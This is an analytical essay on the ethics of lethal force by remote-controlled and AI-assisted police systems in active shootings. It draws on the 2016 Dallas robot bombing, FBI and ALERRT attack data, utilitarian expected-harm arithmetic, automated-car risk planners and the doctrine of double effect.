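# Lethal force by AI-assisted systems in emergencies: danger to operators and harm to bystanders

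## Active-shooter emergencies, the machines used in them and the people at risk

On 7 July 2016 a gunman opened fire on police as a protest march was ending in downtown Dallas, Texas. WGBH (2016) reported five officers dead and seven wounded. Police cornered the man at a community college and negotiated with him for hours. After the talks broke down and the two sides exchanged fire, police killed him with a bomb carried on the arm of a remote-controlled robot. US police had never before used a robot to kill someone, according to Texas and national experts cited by The Texas Tribune (2016).

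Dallas is a well-known example of a wider problem. Police facing an active shooter, and soldiers in a similar crisis, can go in, act from a distance or send a machine. Each choice divides the danger differently between responders and bystanders. Software that helps find and identify people complicates the choice, because it can shorten the search for the gunman but can also identify the wrong person.

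David Brown, then the Dallas police chief, explained the next morning that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger," as quoted in The New Republic. WGBH reported that he also said the gunman had material for explosives, which if true could have endangered people beyond the police cordon as well. At a 2016 press conference, Brown said, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" (KERA News, 2018).

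It is harder to establish how imminent the danger still was. The man had just killed five people and was still shooting at officers when the talks ended, but he had been cornered for hours, so the police may have been able to keep waiting behind cover. That depends on details the public does not have: how often he fired in the last minutes, whether he could hit anyone except the officers surrounding him, and whether he had a working bomb. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. KUT reported that the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts were still being withheld then, and CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* noted that little more was known about the decision to use the robot. The grand jury's decision settled the criminal case but gave outsiders no way to check the chief's account. Activists were still uneasy about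 lethal robots, according to the headline of Atlanta Black Star's *No Charges for Officers Involved In Death of Dallas Sniper* (2018).

Here, the *attacker* is the person whose violence the police or soldiers are trying to stop. An *operator* is a person who runs the system or acts alongside it, such as an officer at the scene, a soldier, or a pilot who is miles away and can't be shot. Everyone else in danger is a *bystander*, including hostages and people whom the police mistake for the attacker, such as a shop customer who has drawn a gun to fight back.

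### Who finds the target, who identifies it and who fires

To use force on the right person, humans or machines have to find someone, establish that this is the attacker, and decide to fire. Machines differ in how much of this work they do.

| | Who finds the target | Who identifies it | Who decides to fire | Police example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled system | A person, usually through a camera | A person | A person, for every use of force | The Dallas robot |
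| AI-assisted system | Software, a person or both | Software, a person or both | A person keeps some part of the decision, perhaps with software advising | Face recognition in investigations |
| Autonomous weapon | The machine | The machine | The machine, once a person has activated it | None publicly acknowledged |

The Dallas robot belongs in the first row, as would the armed robots that San Francisco's lawmakers argued over in 2022. Face recognition is a partial police example of the second kind, because it identifies people but has no weapon attached. The software compares a face from a camera with stored photographs and returns likely matches, and an officer decides what to do about them. The existing cases of the third kind are military, such as ships' guns that, once switched on, fire at incoming missiles without a further command.

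This classification considers only a machine's part in the use of force. A robot that climbs the stairs by itself is still remote-controlled if a person finds the gunman on the screen, recognises him and gives the order to fire. The same robot would be an AI-assisted system if it had software that drew a box around a figure in a dark room and labelled it "armed". The pilot would still press the button, but would do so partly because of the label.

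### How long attacks last and how they end

The FBI defines an active shooter as one or more people "actively engaged in killing or attempting to kill people in a populated area". According to its *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025), it may leave out gang and drug violence, domestic disputes, and sieges in which someone has barricaded himself or taken hostages. The last exclusion is a problem here because the Dallas incident began as an active shooting and ended as a siege. Statistics on active shootings are a poor guide to sieges, in which police may have hours to think.

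The newest edition of the FBI's report, released on 30 July 2026, covers 2025. It lists 34 attacks, in which 51 people were killed and 115 wounded, according to *FBI Active Shooter Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the security firm TAL Global. There were 24 attacks in 2024. The 2025 total was still below the five-year average of about 43, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026).

These counts are probably too low. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, Riedman applied the FBI's own definition and found eight attacks at primary and secondary schools in 2025, where the FBI listed two at high schools and two on college campuses. Part of the gap arises because the FBI did not classify the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis, in which two children died, under education. Riedman, who created the K-12 School Shooting Database, suspects political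 motives, but he infers them from the pattern of omissions and offers no direct evidence. His list of omitted cases is useful even if he is wrong about the motives.

The main source of data over a longer period is the Advanced Law Enforcement Rapid Response Training Center (ALERRT) at Texas State University, which trains police officers and works with the FBI on the list of attacks. The City of Madison's *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025), a handout based on that list, covers 597 attacks, including 40 in which the main weapon was a blade or a vehicle. Of the 597 attacks, 348 (58%) ended before police arrived. The attacker fled in 187 of these cases and killed himself in 81; civilians subdued him in 53 and shot him in 27. Of the 249 attacks that ended after police arrived, officers shot the attacker in 132 and subdued him in 54. Another 47 attackers killed themselves and 16 surrendered.

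In the ALERRT breakdown, police were present at the end of about four attacks in ten and shot the attacker in about two in ten. Riedman writes that in only five of the FBI's 34 attacks in 2025 police killed the shooter or the shooter killed himself as they arrived, and he concludes that 85% ended without police intervention. That conclusion is too strong because it treats a gunman who puts down his weapon when officers appear as one they did nothing to stop, so the ALERRT figures are the better guide. Even by ALERRT's count, a machine that travels with the police could affect only a minority of attacks. One that is already in the building, like the remotely piloted drones now offered to schools, might reach more of them.

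Nearly all active-shooter emergencies are brief. An FBI study of 160 incidents between 2000 and 2013 found that most of those with a known duration ended within five minutes, according to Hot Air's *Experts* (2022). The police trainer Greg Ellifritz, summarising research by ALERRT's J. Pete Blair, gives a median of three minutes from the first report to the end of the event, and the same median for police arrival. Within nine minutes, 73% of attackers had stopped shooting. The NCJA, an American criminal-justice association, noted in its summary of a *New York Times* review of the Texas State data that the arrival figure is based on patchy records.

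Police also need time to stop the attack after they arrive. Blair, Nichols and colleagues put the average arrival time at three minutes and then add "several minutes to locate and stop the shooter". If software can save lives by finding people faster, it is most likely to do so in those later minutes, when officers are inside a building and do not know which way to go.

In three of the four school attacks in the FBI's figures for 2024, the attackers killed themselves before any officer arrived. The averages misleadingly suggest that officers arrived about halfway through the attacks, since police took 1 minute 48 seconds to respond and the attacks lasted 3 minutes 18 seconds. But the FBI measures response time from dispatch and duration from the first shot, so the response time leaves out the time it takes someone to call for help. Four cases are also too few for an average to mean much.

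### How often attackers shoot the officers who respond

Police used to wait for a specialist tactical team to enter first. At Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, where 12 students and a teacher died, nearly an hour passed before one went in, as Hot Air recounts. Departments then began sending in the first four or five officers to arrive, and more recently they have told officers to go in alone if they must.

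Blair and Duron (2022), in *How police officers are shot and killed during active shooter events*, explain the change in police tactics since Columbine using Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of accidents in high-technology systems. Perrow argued that accidents are to be expected where a system has many interacting parts (complexity) and trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next (tight coupling). At Columbine the police reduced both for themselves by keeping patrol officers at a distance and leaving the difficult work to specialists, but this left the attackers among the students. Officers who go straight in deliberately accept the complexity and coupling so that the attacker has to deal with them and has less time to kill others. A robot is appealing largely because it might occupy the attacker in the same way without putting an officer within his reach.

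Tactical Science's *25 Years of Data on Officers Shot During Active Shooter Events*, a newsletter post from ALERRT, has the most recent count of officers shot in these attacks. Attackers shot at least one officer in 72 of the 597 attacks it covers. They ambushed some of these officers at the start, often while the officers were standing guard, and more than half of those ambushed died. Not counting the ambushed officers, attackers shot 104 responding officers in 59 attacks, and about one in eight of them died.

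At least one officer was shot in 59 of the 597 attacks, or about one in ten, but the 597 include attacks that ended before police arrived. Dividing the 59 by the 249 attacks that ended after police arrived gives about 24%. This figure is rough because some officers were shot while pursuing an attacker who had already fled. Still, when police arrive before an attack ends, the chance that at least one officer is shot seems closer to one in four than one in ten. The risk to any single officer is lower because several usually respond.

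The danger to officers may have eased a little. Blair and Duron found that, including ambushes, an officer was shot in one of every six attacks from 2000 to 2018. With six more years of data, the rate is one in eight. Tactical Science warns in a post against crediting better training for the drop. In about a tenth of recent cases, someone leaves a quarrel, returns with a gun, fires and leaves again. In about 43% of recent attacks, the attacker flees before police arrive, so fewer officers encounter the attacker.

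More than three-quarters of the responding officers whose position is known were outdoors when they were hit, many of them in or beside their cars. ALERRT's researchers conclude that the outside is more dangerous than the inside and that training should change accordingly. But the relative danger also depends on how many officers were in each place. If there were five officers outside for every one inside, the inside could still be more dangerous for each officer. The finding is still a reason for caution about buying a robot to send inside, because many of the officers who were shot had not yet reached the door.

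Most of the people killed by active shooters are bystanders. The FBI counted 358 civilians, seven police officers and four security staff killed from 2020 to 2024. These attacks also account for little of the total danger in police work. The *2025 Blue Alert Officers Shot Year End Report*, from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, lists 347 officers shot that year, 4 of them in active-shooter incidents and 102 on disturbance calls. Active shootings are rare but unusually dangerous for the officers who enter them. Neither set of figures measures how many more civilians would have died if the officers had stayed outside.

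### Three ways in which bystanders come to harm

The attacker goes on killing while the police delay. The change after Columbine was meant to reduce this harm, and the public blamed the police for it at Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, where officers waited for over an hour outside the classrooms. Wounded people also die during the delay because medics cannot reach them. When police hold back for their own safety, they lower the danger to themselves and raise it for the people inside, which is known as *risk transfer*.

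Force can also harm people other than its target. Bullets can miss, or pass through a wall or the attacker. An explosive can harm anyone within its range, so the one the Dallas police used would also have endangered a hostage in the room. The likely harm depends on the weapon and on who is nearby, and a robot's camera may not show someone lying behind a desk.

The third way is mistaken identity. Civilians stopped the attacker in 80 of the 597 attacks ALERRT recorded, 27 times by shooting him. Officers who arrive a minute later find a rescuer holding a gun. At Lakewood Church in Houston in February 2024, two off-duty officers working as security guards killed the attacker. Anyone arriving at such a scene, or watching it on a screen, has to tell the guards from the attacker. Police also misidentify objects. Riedman describes two school incidents in 2025 in which they mistook replica guns for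 real ones, because the two look alike until someone inspects them closely.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another. Faster entry gives the attacker less time to hurt people, but it also gives the officer less time to see who is in front of him. The trade-off can be small, at least in training. Blair and Duron describe a simulator study by Taylor in which officers who held their guns low, and did not aim until they had to, made substantially fewer mistakes about whom to shoot and fired only slightly later. But a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of being shot, which presumably makes officers raise their guns early.

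### The ethical and legal terms

Two broad approaches in moral philosophy disagree about how to weigh such harms. A *utilitarian* judges an act by its consequences for everyone affected, counting equal harms equally no matter who suffers them. In an emergency, that usually means choosing the option with the least expected death and injury. *Deontological* views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to less harm overall, and most of these views include deliberately killing an innocent person among such acts.

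Three further requirements come up in both law and ethics, and Dallas is a fair test of each.

*Necessity* requires that no less harmful means would stop the threat. Brown appealed to necessity when he said that the police saw no other option. A critic can reply that a machine changes the options, because no officer has to approach, and that the police might therefore have been able to wait longer or to send the robot with something less lethal.

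*Proportionality* requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm prevented or, in war, to the military advantage gained. Killing a man who has shot five people and is still firing will seem proportionate to most observers. The requirement becomes hard to meet when the blast that kills him would also kill bystanders.

*Imminence* requires that the threat be about to cause harm. Even an extremely dangerous man may not meet that test, for instance if he is trapped, everyone in his line of fire can withdraw, and he has no other way to reach anyone. If the Dallas gunman could have set off a bomb at any moment, he easily met the test. If he could only shoot at officers who chose to stay within range, the answer depends on whether they could have pulled back without letting him escape, and the evidence made public by January 2018 did not settle that.

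## Choosing the option with the least expected harm

Utilitarians hold that police should end a shooting in whichever way results in the fewest deaths, whether of pupils or officers. They see this as a way of taking every victim seriously. If police knowingly reject the option with the lowest toll, someone dies who could have lived, and the police owe that person's family a better explanation than that they were following a rule.

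Nobody knows the toll in advance, so utilitarians compare expected deaths: each possible number of deaths multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance that three people die counts as 0.3 of a death. The expected loss L of an option is

L = B + vO

where B is the expected number of bystander deaths, O is the expected number of operator deaths, and v is the weight of an operator's life compared with a bystander's.

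A strict utilitarian sets v at 1. Someone who thinks officers signed up for danger will set it lower, and someone who wants to protect officers first will set it higher. The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses these three positions in *Police Shootings* (2019), a blog post about officers who shoot people they mistake for a threat. He accepts that the duty to "protect and serve" might justify giving civilians some extra weight, and that ordinary self-interest might justify giving the officer some. He doubts that either could justify much extra weight, so on his view v is close to 1.

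### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a gunman is moving through a large building where many people are still hiding, and the police have four options. The figures below are invented. The last two columns take the attacker's life into account.

| Option | B | O | L when v = 1 | Attacker's chance of dying | L plus the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers enter now | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
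| An armed machine attacks | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Police wait | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| An unarmed machine distracts the gunman, then officers enter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

If the police have no unarmed machine, a strict utilitarian sends the armed one, because 1.3 expected deaths is fewer than 1.4. Compared with immediate entry, the armed machine adds 0.3 expected bystander deaths and prevents 0.4 expected operator deaths, so the two options tie when v is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. Anyone who gives an officer's life less than three-quarters of the weight of a bystander's should send the officers in. Waiting is worse than the armed machine for both groups, so no value of v justifies it.

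An unarmed machine removes most of this disagreement. Using it to distract the gunman before officers enter is better for both bystanders and officers than immediate entry, whatever the value of v. It is also better than using the armed machine unless v is above 2, meaning that one officer's life counts for more than two bystanders' lives. Police may therefore gain more by looking for another option than by settling the value of v.

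Small differences in expected deaths can also change the choice between entry and the armed machine. If the machine would actually kill 1.5 bystanders on average, perhaps because its camera misses someone behind a desk, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.25 and a strict utilitarian would send the officers in. An error of 0.2 deaths is enough to reverse the decision, and no police commander can estimate deaths that precisely.

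The invented figure for danger to officers is also well above average. ALERRT's counts imply about 13 deaths among responding officers, or roughly 0.05 for each attack that ended after police arrived. If O for immediate entry were 0.05, with everything else unchanged, the armed machine would be the better choice only for someone who valued an officer's life at more than six bystanders' lives. A utilitarian who wants to send an armed machine therefore has to show that the case is much more dangerous than average, such as one where a gunman with a rifle covers the only staircase.

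A strict utilitarian must also count the attacker. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics*, a commentary that defended the Dallas decision, describes deadly force as a "numbers game" of protecting the most people, including the perpetrator. In the example, the armed machine is certain to kill the attacker, but he has a 30% chance of surviving if officers enter. Counting his life equally brings the totals to 2.3 for the armed machine and 2.1 for entry. Entry has the lower total of the two whenever his life is given more than a third of the weight of anyone else's. The unarmed machine is still the best option, at 1.5.

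An experiment gives some support for this option. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), male students and university staff played the gunman for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. The 30 who faced no robot hit 35.2 people on average. When a robot raced into the player's path with lights, a siren and smoke, the average fell 46.6%, to 18.8. The smoke probably caused most of the drop, since the average was still 32.1 with a robot that only got in the way, and lights and a siren lowered it only to 29.2.

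These figures probably overstate the robot's benefit. The group without a robot came from an earlier study, the simulated robots had no sensor errors or delays, and no officers or medics had to find their way through the smoke. McClurg also warns that a real attacker could learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. In *Developing a Discrete-Event Simulator of School Shooter Behavior from VR Data*, McClurg and Wagner (2026) describe a simulator they have since built from the players' behaviour to test more tactics than they could with volunteers. Any unrealistic behaviour by the players will carry over into the simulator.

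### How sure police should be before they shoot

The example assumes that the police know who the gunman is. Often they have to decide whether to use lethal force against someone who may be harmless. Page (2023) points out in *Defensive Killing by Police* that an officer who waits to see what a person is drawing from a pocket is more likely to be killed if it is a gun.

The same kind of arithmetic gives a threshold for shooting. Let p be the probability that the person is a real attacker, and h the number of other people he would be expected to kill if he is an attacker and the police don't shoot. Shooting has a 1 − p chance of killing an innocent person. Not shooting would lead to an expected p × h deaths. Excluding the attacker's own death, shooting leads to fewer expected deaths when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + h).

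If a real attacker would certainly kill the officer and nobody else, h is 1 and the threshold is one half. This matches the philosopher Christian Coons's standard that officers should shoot only when a threat is probable. In *How Many Police Shootings Are Tragic Mistakes?* (2018), Coons judges police killings by their national total, because accounts of individual cases conflict. In Chappell's summary of the estimate, attackers killed about 30 American officers a year, and on-duty police killed about 600 people. If both sides were equally likely to fire the first lethal shot, 30 dead officers would imply about 60 mortal threats a year. Allowing for police body armour and better marksmanship raises the figure, but it stays below 150. Police would then have killed about 450 people a year without facing a mortal threat. Chappell calls the estimate very rough, and it leaves out threats to people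 other than the police.

Chappell thinks Coons's standard is too lax, because officers survive most attempts to kill them. If a real attacker has a one-in-ten chance of killing the officer, h is 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 91%. Chappell concludes that the standard should be close to "beyond a reasonable doubt", but one step in his argument is wrong. He says that police minimise deaths by choosing the standard at which officer deaths equal mistaken killings. Total deaths are lowest when tightening the standard slightly further would cause as many officer deaths as it prevented mistaken killings, and at that point the two totals may be very different. His conclusion still holds if officers usually survive.

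The threshold matters even more when police use a machine. If the suspect can reach only a robot, h is zero and police have no reason to shoot on suspicion. In an active shooting, however, holding fire can lead to many deaths. If a real attacker would kill three more people, the threshold is 25%, so shooting someone whom software rates as 30% likely to be the gunman would have a lower expected loss than holding fire. Yet that person is more likely to be a pupil or a security guard than the attacker. Chappell himself says that police should not kill someone who is very likely to be innocent. A utilitarian can answer that police nearly always have another choice, such as shouting a warning or looking again, but a strict utilitarian would have to accept the shot if they had none.

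### Judging a standing policy

The calculation so far has been done separately for each shooting, as an *act utilitarian* would do it. A *rule utilitarian* asks which rule would have the best results if police or soldiers generally followed it, and then judges each act by that rule.

Philosophers worked out much of this position in arguments about war. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel, a critic of utilitarianism, granted that utilitarians have strong reasons to respect limits that most people already accept, because one successful exception can set a disastrous precedent. Brandt (1972) replied in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* that rules can bind soldiers absolutely even though the reason for having them is their long-run benefit. Shaw goes further and claims that utilitarianism gives the accepted rules of war their most plausible moral basis. *A rule-utilitarian defense of noncombatant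 immunity* (Nathanson, 2012) defends the protection of civilians on the same grounds.

For armed police machines, a rule utilitarian has to consider at least overuse, surrender, trust and recruitment. Overuse can quickly cancel the benefit. In the invented example, using the armed machine instead of immediate entry prevents an average of 0.1 deaths each time, not counting the attacker's. Ten such uses save one life on average. If having the machine also leads police to kill one person they would otherwise have talked into giving up, that death offsets the life saved.

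A policy also affects whether attackers surrender. A robot carrying a bomb cannot take someone who gives up into custody, as officers can. Police also use robots in negotiations and, according to Brookings, to deliver pizza. Once a department has killed someone with a robot, the next person under siege has reason to keep every robot away, including one bringing a telephone. That could make sieges harder to end peacefully, although this is a prediction and the effect may be small.

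Brookings also worries about trust, because officers who work through a machine lose contact with the community and may come to see suspects as threats to eliminate. For a utilitarian, trust matters because people who distrust the police may wait longer to call them or tell them less. The median attack lasts three minutes, so even a short delay in calling can lead to more deaths.

However, if a department expects its officers to accept much more danger than neighbouring departments do, some will leave, fewer people will apply, and the remaining officers may take longer to reach an attack. A rule utilitarian could therefore favour a policy that protects officers more than v = 1 would in a single case, without believing that officers' lives are worth more. The argument needs evidence that officers would leave, since a department could otherwise use it to excuse almost any caution.

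Depending on how large these effects are, a rule utilitarian might ban armed machines or allow them only in narrow conditions, such as when no bystander is within range of the weapon. A familiar objection is that police will one day face a case in which breaking the rule would clearly save lives. Following the rule in that case looks like rule worship, but allowing exceptions whenever they seem beneficial brings back case-by-case calculation.

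In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) distinguished two levels of moral thinking. He argued that people should learn general principles that usually lead to the best results, so that they have them ready under pressure, and use more specific principles for particular cases. *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* similarly argues that a military leader will generally do the most good by being firmly committed to the rules of war, and that armies would need intensive moral training to produce that commitment. Legal rules can work in the same way. According to *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, the law of war aims to reduce net harm, but a soldier who breaks one of its unqualified rules cannot plead that he chose the lesser evil.

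### Automated cars that divide risk

Engineers of automated cars have had to put similar weights into software. The people in the car correspond roughly to the operators, and pedestrians and cyclists to the bystanders. The car has to choose a path several times a second, and each path divides the risk among these people differently.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this division explicit. It generates many possible paths and, for each one, calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact. The designers deliberately left out age and sex. The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available, and then picks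 the path with the lowest penalty score.

Part of that cost is plainly utilitarian. The *Bayes principle* adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people:

J = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

Choosing the option with the least expected harm is the same idea as L with v set at 1, except that it covers injuries and takes an average. Geisslinger and colleagues thought this was not enough because a low total can include a very high risk to one person. They added a penalty for unequal risks and another for the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. They also gave less weight to risks to people who had created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

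The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave pedestrians and cyclists much lower risks than the selfish planner did, while raising the car's own risk by a smaller amount. In the simulated crashes, however, other road users as a whole suffered about the same total harm under both planners. The researchers left the responsibility rule out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

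Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested something closer to different values of v. In 683 simulated scenarios, their car minimised its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it shifted so much risk onto the car. Giving operators no weight can therefore lead to more harm overall.

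A self-driving car trained to protect only itself can still make other road users safer. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving program on recorded American traffic and tested it on 75 new scenarios. With the strictest limit on risk, the version trained to protect everyone gave other road users the lowest risk. But the version trained to protect only itself was also safer for them than one trained without any explicit limit on risk, because a car that avoids collisions also protects the people it might have hit. In a shooting, by contrast, officers who protect themselves by staying outside give the gunman longer to kill the people inside.

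Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) accepted part of the utilitarian case. It said programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows beforehand who will be in the accident, so everyone has reason to agree, much as people accept a vaccination programme that will harm a few of them. But the commission prohibited offsetting one victim against another, and ruled that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

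The armed machine in the worked example would fail the commission's test. It removes the danger to officers but raises expected bystander deaths from 1.0 to 1.3 compared with immediate entry, so bystanders have no reason to agree to it in advance. Distracting the gunman lowers the danger to both groups, though more for the officers, so both would have reason to prefer it. The ban on sacrificing the uninvolved is harder to apply to police, because a driver creates traffic risk while officers respond to a danger someone else created. It would apply more clearly to a new danger that the police introduced, such as a bomb.

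### Whether anyone can know the probabilities in time

Brookings observes that deadly encounters rarely leave officers time to think through each step. Officers in a corridor cannot estimate B to one decimal place. Hare argues that they don't have to, because others can do most of the calculation beforehand and teach them the result. Rough estimates are also enough when the options differ greatly in expected harm. In the worked example, waiting would still be the worst choice for a strict utilitarian even if its expected bystander deaths were half the stated figure.

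This reply does not help much with the choice between entry and the armed machine, which differ by only 0.1 expected deaths. Car engineers can estimate harm from a large national database of crashes, and Geisslinger and colleagues still warn that any bias in their risk model would affect the car's decisions. Police have no comparable record of armed robots. Picking the lowest of several uncertain estimates also tends to favour the most optimistic one, and estimates for a new machine, including the unarmed robot, are likely to be the least reliable. When the difference between two options is smaller than the likely error, it makes sense to prefer one that police can still change, such as waiting before going in, over one they cannot undo, such as setting off an explosive.

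### Whether it matters who does the killing

Adding up deaths also leaves out who caused them. Suppose the gunman causes 0.9 of the 1.0 expected bystander deaths under immediate entry, and stray police bullets cause the other 0.1. Under the armed machine, suppose the gunman causes 0.7 of the 1.3 expected deaths and the machine causes 0.6. The expected number of bystanders killed by police would then be six times as high with the machine, yet at v = 1 the machine still has the lower L, by 0.1. Nagel had this sort of omission in mind when he complained that utilitarianism, even with refinements, leaves large parts of ethics unexplained.

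A utilitarian will answer that death is just as bad for a bystander when the gunman causes it. Who caused the death can still matter indirectly, because people may lose more trust in the police when officers kill a bystander than when they fail to save one. Utilitarians can also give less weight to harm to people who created the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues did this, but never let the weight fall to zero. Chappell similarly allows that one might reasonably expect aggressive criminals to bear more of the risk. If harm to the attacker counts half as much, immediate entry still has the lower expected harm in the example, at 1.75 compared with 1.8 for the armed machine.

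But this adjustment separates the guilty from the innocent, and the objection concerns two innocent people, one killed by the gunman and the other by the police. To answer it, the formula would have to give more weight to deaths that the police cause, regardless of the effect on trust. Strict utilitarianism does not allow that extra weight. L also treats deaths that police intend the same as deaths they only foresee, although the doctrine of double effect holds that the difference is morally important.

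The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving could not settle the matter either. It held that killing one person to save several is always wrong, but added that the answer might be different when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. Requiring the option that kills the fewest people then seemed reasonable, but the members could not agree on this and asked for further study. An active shooting is often such a case, because the gunman already threatens everyone in the building.

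## Moral limits on killing innocent people to save others

Deontologists can explain why it matters who does the killing. Most hold that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. Police who wait outside a building may be certain that the gunman will kill again, but they don't kill anyone themselves. Many deontologists also make the separate claim that intending a death is worse than causing one as a foreseen side effect. An officer whose bullet goes through a wall may kill someone without intending to.

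The philosopher McMahan (2010) writes in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that in practice nearly everyone treats killing as worse than letting die, including people whose theory denies it. Most people think a woman may save her own life instead of the lives of two strangers, but may not save herself by doing something that will kill even one innocent person, whether or not she intends the death.

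Even a small extra weight on killing can change what police should do. In the invented example of the armed machine, sending officers in becomes the better choice once a death the police cause counts for more than 1.2 deaths they fail to prevent. But many deontologists would also reject this weighting. They think an innocent person has a right not to be killed by the police, and that this right can't simply be weighed against other people's deaths.

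### Double effect in three shootings

An absolute ban on causing innocent deaths would stop police from firing whenever a bullet might go astray. The doctrine of *double effect* avoids this by treating deaths that are a side effect differently from deaths that are a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may defend themselves with force that kills if they intend to save their own lives and use no more violence than they need. The usual modern example compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One wants the civilians dead to break the enemy's morale, while the other is attacking a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine can permit the second attack while forbidding the first.

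Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions:

- The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person acting intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect require people to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer thinks this includes accepting more danger themselves. Traditional Catholic teaching never permits intentionally killing innocent people. Some secular versions require only a stronger justification for an intended harm than for the same harm as a side effect.

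Suppose an officer has a clear shot at a gunman who is firing into a crowd, and a woman is crouching behind the gunman. The shot would work just as well if she were somewhere else, so harming her is not the officer's means of stopping him. Whether the officer may shoot then depends on whether the danger to her is proportionate and whether he can avoid it. A one-in-twenty chance of hitting her is probably proportionate if the gunman is about to kill several people. But if the officer could get her out of the line of fire by taking two steps to the left, he should move first, unless the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

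Using an explosive in an occupied building is much harder to justify. The police need not intend to harm the occupants either, but they cannot aim the blast to avoid them. Police who send the explosive on a robot are also less likely to be in immediate danger, so they may have time to try something else.

The explosive also raises the *problem of closeness*. Suppose the gunman has strapped a bomb to a hostage and the police blow it up. They could claim that they intended to destroy the bomb and foresaw but did not intend the hostage's death, but destroying the bomb and killing her are so closely connected that the claim is hard to believe. Philosophers disagree about how close is too close. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the victim's involvement serves the agent's purpose. Someone who shoves a soldier onto a grenade to shield others uses the soldier in this way, even if he hopes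 the soldier will survive. Police who set off a bomb near a gunman don't use the hostage standing next to him, because her presence doesn't help them. It is less clear how Quinn's test applies to the hostage with the bomb strapped to her.

There is also some evidence that people do not apply the distinction neutrally. Joshua Knobe found that they are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A review board that already thinks a shooting was wrong may therefore be quicker to decide that the officer intended the bystander's death.

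Suppose software wrongly labels a shop customer as the gunman, and an officer shoots and kills him. The officer aimed at the customer, so the death was not a side effect. Because his mistake was about who the customer was, the officer can't defend the shot by comparing this death with the lives he hoped to save. He has to show that he had good grounds for thinking the customer was the gunman.

The European Court of Human Rights restated a legal test for mistaken uses of force in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). Force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief that the officer had good reasons to hold at the time, even if the belief turns out to be false. With an AI-assisted system, whether the officer had good reasons would depend on how reliable the system's label was, whether anything he saw contradicted it, and whether he had time to look again.

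If a police department's managers know that the software they are buying sometimes labels the wrong person, they can foresee that officers may kill innocent people because of it, although they don't want this and can't know who the victims will be. Mistaken shootings are then a side effect of the purchase, and the managers need a proportionate reason to accept the risk and must make a serious effort to reduce it. However good that reason is, it does not justify an officer in shooting a particular person. If the software rates someone as 30% likely to be the gunman, an officer who shoots is aiming at someone he knows is probably innocent, so he can't call the death a side effect or claim that he honestly took the person for the attacker. A strict utilitarian might still accept the shot if enough lives were at stake.

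### People whom the rescue is meant to save

The principle of double effect gives little guidance on which innocent people should bear the danger when someone must. McMahan discusses this question in the context of war, though he thinks it applies to any defence of other people. One of his cases is NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, in which pilots flew too high for Serbian guns to reach them. NATO lost nobody, but it killed more civilians than it would have at lower altitude, including some ethnic Albanians, the people it had come to protect.

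McMahan uses "bystander" only for people who have nothing to gain from the rescue. If the word covers anyone in danger who is neither an attacker nor an operator, then bystanders are either beneficiaries or outsiders under his argument. A *beneficiary* is someone whose overall risk of harm is lower because of the rescue, even counting the new danger it creates. An *outsider* is exposed to that new danger but gains nothing from the rescue.

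In McMahan's main example, a government has imprisoned 100 innocent civilians and will kill 50 of them, chosen at random. Soldiers can prevent this in only two ways. One would kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the other would kill five civilians from a neutral country. McMahan thinks the soldiers should choose the first. It raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so each has reason to accept the risk, whereas the neutral civilians would die entirely for the sake of others.

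Some of the five dead prisoners might have survived if the soldiers had done nothing, so they end up worse off. McMahan replies that the plan should be judged by the prisoners' prospects when the soldiers adopt it. At that point, every prisoner has reason to want the plan, even knowing that it may go badly for some of them.

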